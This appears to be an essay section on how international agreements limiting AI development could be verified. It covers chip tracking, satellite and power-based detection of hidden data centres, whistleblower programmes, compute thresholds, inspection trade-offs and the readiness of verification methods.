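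Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, compare verifying AI systems with verifying missiles. A 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors could distinguish them by measuring neutrons from the warheads. No comparable measurement can show that an AI system is harmless, and experts do not agree on how to interpret what happens inside one. They conclude only that arms control for AI isn't ready yet, and they want AI researchers to help develop better tools. They also discuss confidence-building measures that governments could use in the meantime.

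Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) propose relying on threats instead of declarations. A state that tried to dominate through AI would expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The threat works only if the rivals know about the project. A government that gives up on declarations therefore still has to find secret programmes, and may attack a harmless one by mistake.

Biopreparat, the secret Soviet biological weapons programme, supports pessimism about transparency in classified work. The nuclear record is less bleak. The wider powers that inspectors gained after the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme are useful because a bomb needs uranium or plutonium, which inspectors can weigh and trace. An agreement on classified AI might work similarly if outsiders could count chips, even without learning what every chip was doing.

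## Finding undeclared AI computing and what inspection reveals

Outsiders looking for a secret data centre have to combine evidence from chip sales, cooling equipment visible from space, electricity use and people who talk. These signals are weaker than the atmospheric measurements that revealed China's CFC-11 emissions, and no instrument can detect a data centre from another continent that way. They all get weaker as the facility gets smaller.

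### Counting chips

Chips are AI's closest equivalent to the uranium that nuclear inspectors weigh and trace, because so few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan produces almost all the most advanced processors. Three companies make the fast memory used with them, and only the Dutch firm ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, argue that governments could track every new AI chip from the factory to the data centre, and could halt production if tracking failed. They think nobody could build a covert factory for such chips today.

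Chips already in use are harder to account for. Koopmanschap and Barten use figures from the research group Epoch AI, which counted 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. It attributed about 1.1 million of the rest to China and about 3.4 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace much of this remainder too, leaving on the order of a million chips unaccounted for.

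That figure puts a rough ceiling on the size of the largest hidden cluster, but the ceiling depends on the production estimate. If the estimate of 20.2 million were 5% too low, there would be another million chips to find. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't tell you where it is. Epoch AI's public catalogue of data centres, which covers only large and visible sites, accounts for 15% of the chips, or about 3 million. A company whose chips are all on record may still use some of them for classified work.

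*Firmware*, the basic software built into hardware, could let chips report their own location. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, treats this only as a supplement because the technique has too many limitations.

### Cooling plant and electricity

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, which the operator has to remove. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers, although the building may cover only 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. A small building with a row of towers therefore looks odd in a satellite image.

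The table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's account of these signals with the time each site would take to reach 10²⁶ operations, the reporting threshold in the last section's hypothetical agreement. It assumes nobody is trying to hide the sites.

| Size (H100-equivalents) | Power | Time to reach 10²⁶ operations | Cooling plant seen from above | Data centres of at least this power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
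| 100,000 | 100 MW | 29 days | Distinctive | No estimate |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 9½ months | Unusual for the size of building | 335–1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 8 years | Similar to a hospital's or hotel's | Between 1,325 and 30,000 |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 79 years | Ordinary | 10,000–30,000 |

The counts in the last column come from a 2023 study and are probably too low. They also leave out other businesses with a steady demand for power, such as cryptocurrency mines, of which the US government has identified 137. Millions of ordinary commercial customers each use about as much electricity as a 0.1-megawatt data centre.

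Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders could find most unconcealed facilities above about 10 megawatts, but that smaller ones are much harder to detect. They cannot rule out deliberately hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think one at the top of that range would be difficult to hide.

They caution that the 10-megawatt limit rests on a single open study, which tested software for recognising data centres in satellite images. The software recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below it. Four is a very small sample, and software that could find half of all small sites would still miss all four about one time in sixteen. Intelligence agencies may also do better than open researchers, so the true limit could be lower.

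The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* reports worse prospects for finding unknown sites. Images work best for sites of at least 50–100 megawatts, and even these may look too generic to identify unless analysts already know where to look. Suppose software scans 200,000 buildings, two of which are secret data centres, and wrongly flags 0.5% of the others. Inspectors would have about 1,000 false alarms. If electricity records could rule out 98% of those, about 20 would remain, few enough to visit.

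Utilities hold the electricity records, but a government with a secret facility is unlikely to order them to share. Satellites can take pictures without the country's permission. Aircraft take sharper pictures but need access to its airspace.

Images are much better for checking claims about a known site. In April 2025 the developer Khazna announced that the steel structures of its data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, were complete. An image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations, and the steel seemed to be nearing completion only in August. In Memphis, Elon Musk's company xAI had been offered permits for 15 temporary gas turbines at its Colossus data centre. Aerial photographs from April 2025 showed 35. After residents complained, xAI began removing the extra turbines, and a satellite image from October showed 12.

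Estimates of a site's capacity are rough. Epoch AI used the visible cooling equipment at Colossus to estimate its capacity at 200–500 megawatts, while the published figure is 300. A satellite launched in March 2026 can measure heat at a resolution of up to 3.5 metres. This might help show whether a known site is running, but researchers have not yet tested it on data centres.

### People who know

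A large AI project needs researchers, technicians, builders and suppliers, and any of them could report it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* counts 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. These counts probably omit many of the people who built and maintained the data centres.

Suppose 200 people know that a project is illegal, and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. With 20 people, it falls to 18%. A government can choose loyal staff and watch them, so real insiders' decisions are not independent. Biopreparat ran for about fifteen years before Pasechnik defected, and many of its staff presumably knew only their own part of the work.

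*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) proposes anonymous reporting channels, cash rewards, and asylum for whistleblowers and their families. The rewards follow the model of an American programme for reporting securities fraud, which pays informants 10–30% of the money the regulator collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Exposing a secret state programme would not produce a fine to draw on, so the treaty's members would have to fund the rewards themselves.

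*Verifying International Agreements on AI* adds that employees could privately read the parts of their employer's declaration that concern their own work, and meet inspectors regularly in person. An employee who has never seen the declaration can't know that it is false. The regular meetings would make it harder for an employer to silence someone without inspectors noticing. Both measures need the government's cooperation, so they would work better at declared companies than in a secret laboratory. There may also be fewer insiders as AI systems take over more of the research.

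### Why computing power is an imperfect measure

Even a complete count of chips would not show how capable a country's AI is. An agreement based on computing power counts operations but not how much capability each one yields, which keeps rising. It resembles a greenhouse gas inventory that records fuel burned but lacks the emission factors needed to calculate emissions.

Suppose better methods halve the computing needed for a given result every year. After three years, a project that once took 10,000 H100-equivalents would need only 1,250 to finish in the same time, and its cooling plant would look much like a hospital's. Lowering the agreement's threshold to keep up would mean having to find smaller sites. The draft treaty mentioned above would ban training runs over 10²⁴ operations, a total that 1,000 H100-equivalents could reach in about 29 days. It would also require monitoring of clusters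 larger than 16 H100s, a threshold far below anything satellites can identify.

Research takes much less computing than training a finished model. Scher cites an estimate that developers needed fewer than 8 H100-equivalents for about half of the innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. However, engineers report that many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and some of the most important innovations show their full benefit only at scale. A secret team could therefore develop many of its ideas on a few chips but would need far more chips to find out which ones matter. Nobody outside the companies knows how much a chip shortage would slow such a team.

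Developers can also improve a model's results after training by letting it use more computing on each question. A country could therefore keep every training run below the threshold and still gain abilities that the threshold was meant to prevent. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, still defends monitoring training runs for now, because a large run needs chips, power and coordination that outsiders may notice before the model is finished. Daley treats a large run as a warning sign, not a measure of capability. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* predicts that monitoring could not hold back a given capability indefinitely, but could give governments time to understand the newest systems and prepare defences before others can build similar systems.

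### What inspectors learn by accident

In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to check a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so each inspection would have provided some assurance, but it would also have given foreign officials a chance to spy. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

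Daley uses the case to introduce the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's argument about why arms control is rare. A country needs to see enough of its rival's activities to trust that the rival is complying. But the same access may reveal weaknesses that the inspecting country could exploit in a war. The problem is worst where outsiders can't see enough from a distance and forbidden work shares a building with permitted work, as it can in a data centre.

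Suppose a country values an agreement at 20, and its rival will sign only if it expects to catch at least 60% of violations. The country can offer three levels of access.

| Access | Violations caught | Loss from exposed secrets |
|---|---|---|
| Chip counts | 30% | 5 |
| Records of chip use | 60% | 25 |
| Free access to data centres | 90% | 70 |

No level satisfies both sides. The chip counts reveal too little for the rival, and the country would lose more from the other two than it would gain from the agreement. If engineers found a way to check the records of chip use at a loss of only 15, both sides would gain by signing.

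Better technology can also increase the loss again. Daley points out that software good enough to detect a forbidden training run could also extract secrets from the data that inspectors collect. A series of harmless-looking reports might show how often a laboratory runs experiments, or how reliable a country's computing is. The rival can store the reports and analyse them again with better tools in ten years. A cautious government will then release less data, which leaves more doubt about its compliance, and politicians on the other side will demand more access.

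Daley has no evidence of this cycle from an AI agreement, because none exists. Governments have also sometimes accepted exposure that looks more dangerous. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, but each already had a large arsenal that the other did not expect to be able to destroy in a first strike. A government that hopes for a decisive lead in AI has more to lose from revealing its progress.

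### Checking a claim without seeing the work

Confidential declarations are the simplest way to limit exposure. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* separates declarations of who owns large clusters from declarations of what they run. A list of owners and sites gives a competitor little it can use. Declarations of use are much more sensitive, because they would include the model, its training data and its code.

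Under managed access, the two sides agree in advance on what inspectors may see, and the host can cover unrelated equipment, as in nuclear inspections. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues advise governments to build AI facilities away from secret military equipment so that later inspections expose less. This doesn't help when the computing itself is secret. A right to inspect may also go unused. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member country, which can't refuse. Scher notes that no member has ever demanded one.

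More ambitious methods would let a government prove a claim about its computing without showing the work. Harack and colleagues describe one that combines a digital fingerprint with a neutral data centre:

1. While a model trains, secure hardware calculates a fingerprint of the data and code. This is a short string of characters that reveals nothing about the contents but would change if anyone altered them.
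2. The government gives the fingerprint to the other side.
3. Later, it loads the real data and code into a data centre that both sides have built and guard together. Computers there check that they match the fingerprint.
4. The same computers run the other side's tests, which the government can't see, and release only the result, such as whether the model passed.

Inspectors could also repeat segments of a declared training run. If a government had falsified 5% of the segments in a long training run, inspectors who repeated 60 segments chosen at random would find at least one false segment about 95% of the time (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). However, repeated runs match the original only approximately, and researchers have found ways to produce convincing records of training that never happened, so the method needs further tests.

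To find undeclared work on declared chips, inspectors could compare the chips' total computing with the amount the declared projects needed. If 10,000 chips ran for 30 days, they provided 300,000 chip-days. If the declared projects needed only 240,000, the government would have to explain the other fifth. Inspectors could estimate the total from power meters without reading any data, but the meters are too imprecise to catch small discrepancies.

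### How ready the methods are

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper that had not been peer-reviewed, compares six approaches that could each, in principle, cover the whole task.

| Approach | State in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | Partly available, but probably hackable |
| Devices that record data passing between chips | Need research; the best versions require redesigned hardware |
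| Power meters and other sensors, with repeated runs | Need research; could fit existing chips |
| Whistleblower programmes | Ready; effectiveness unclear |
| Interviews with staff | Simple, with precedents; effectiveness unclear |
| National intelligence | In use; effectiveness unclear |

Harack and colleagues reach a similar judgement. They think governments could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. They expect new features inside chips to take several years to design and spread, while separate devices might take only months. For AI in weapons, they expect verification to remain limited even after five years. The two reports share an author, Miles Brundage, so their agreement is weaker support than it would be if they were independent.

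Harack and colleagues think existing chip security features could be put to use quickly on part of the world's AI chips. The UK's AI Security Institute has already tried these features in a pilot with Anthropic to test a model confidentially. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* is somewhat more doubtful, since Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in its own and a competitor's versions of this technology in 2024 alone. A pilot between a friendly government and a willing company doesn't show that the features would withstand a hostile state that owns the chips. Replacing 4 million insecure chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

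The five-year estimate also depends on governments making the effort. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists the main grants for this research, which totalled $4.1 million in 2024, with another $2–10 million expected in 2025. These sums are tiny compared with the price of a single large data centre.

Most of the technical work addresses computing that inspectors already know about. Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed eight proposals for AI agreements and found that the proposals focused more on controlling declared chips than on finding undeclared ones. A fingerprint can prove that a declared training run followed the rules, but the operators of a hidden facility would never submit one.
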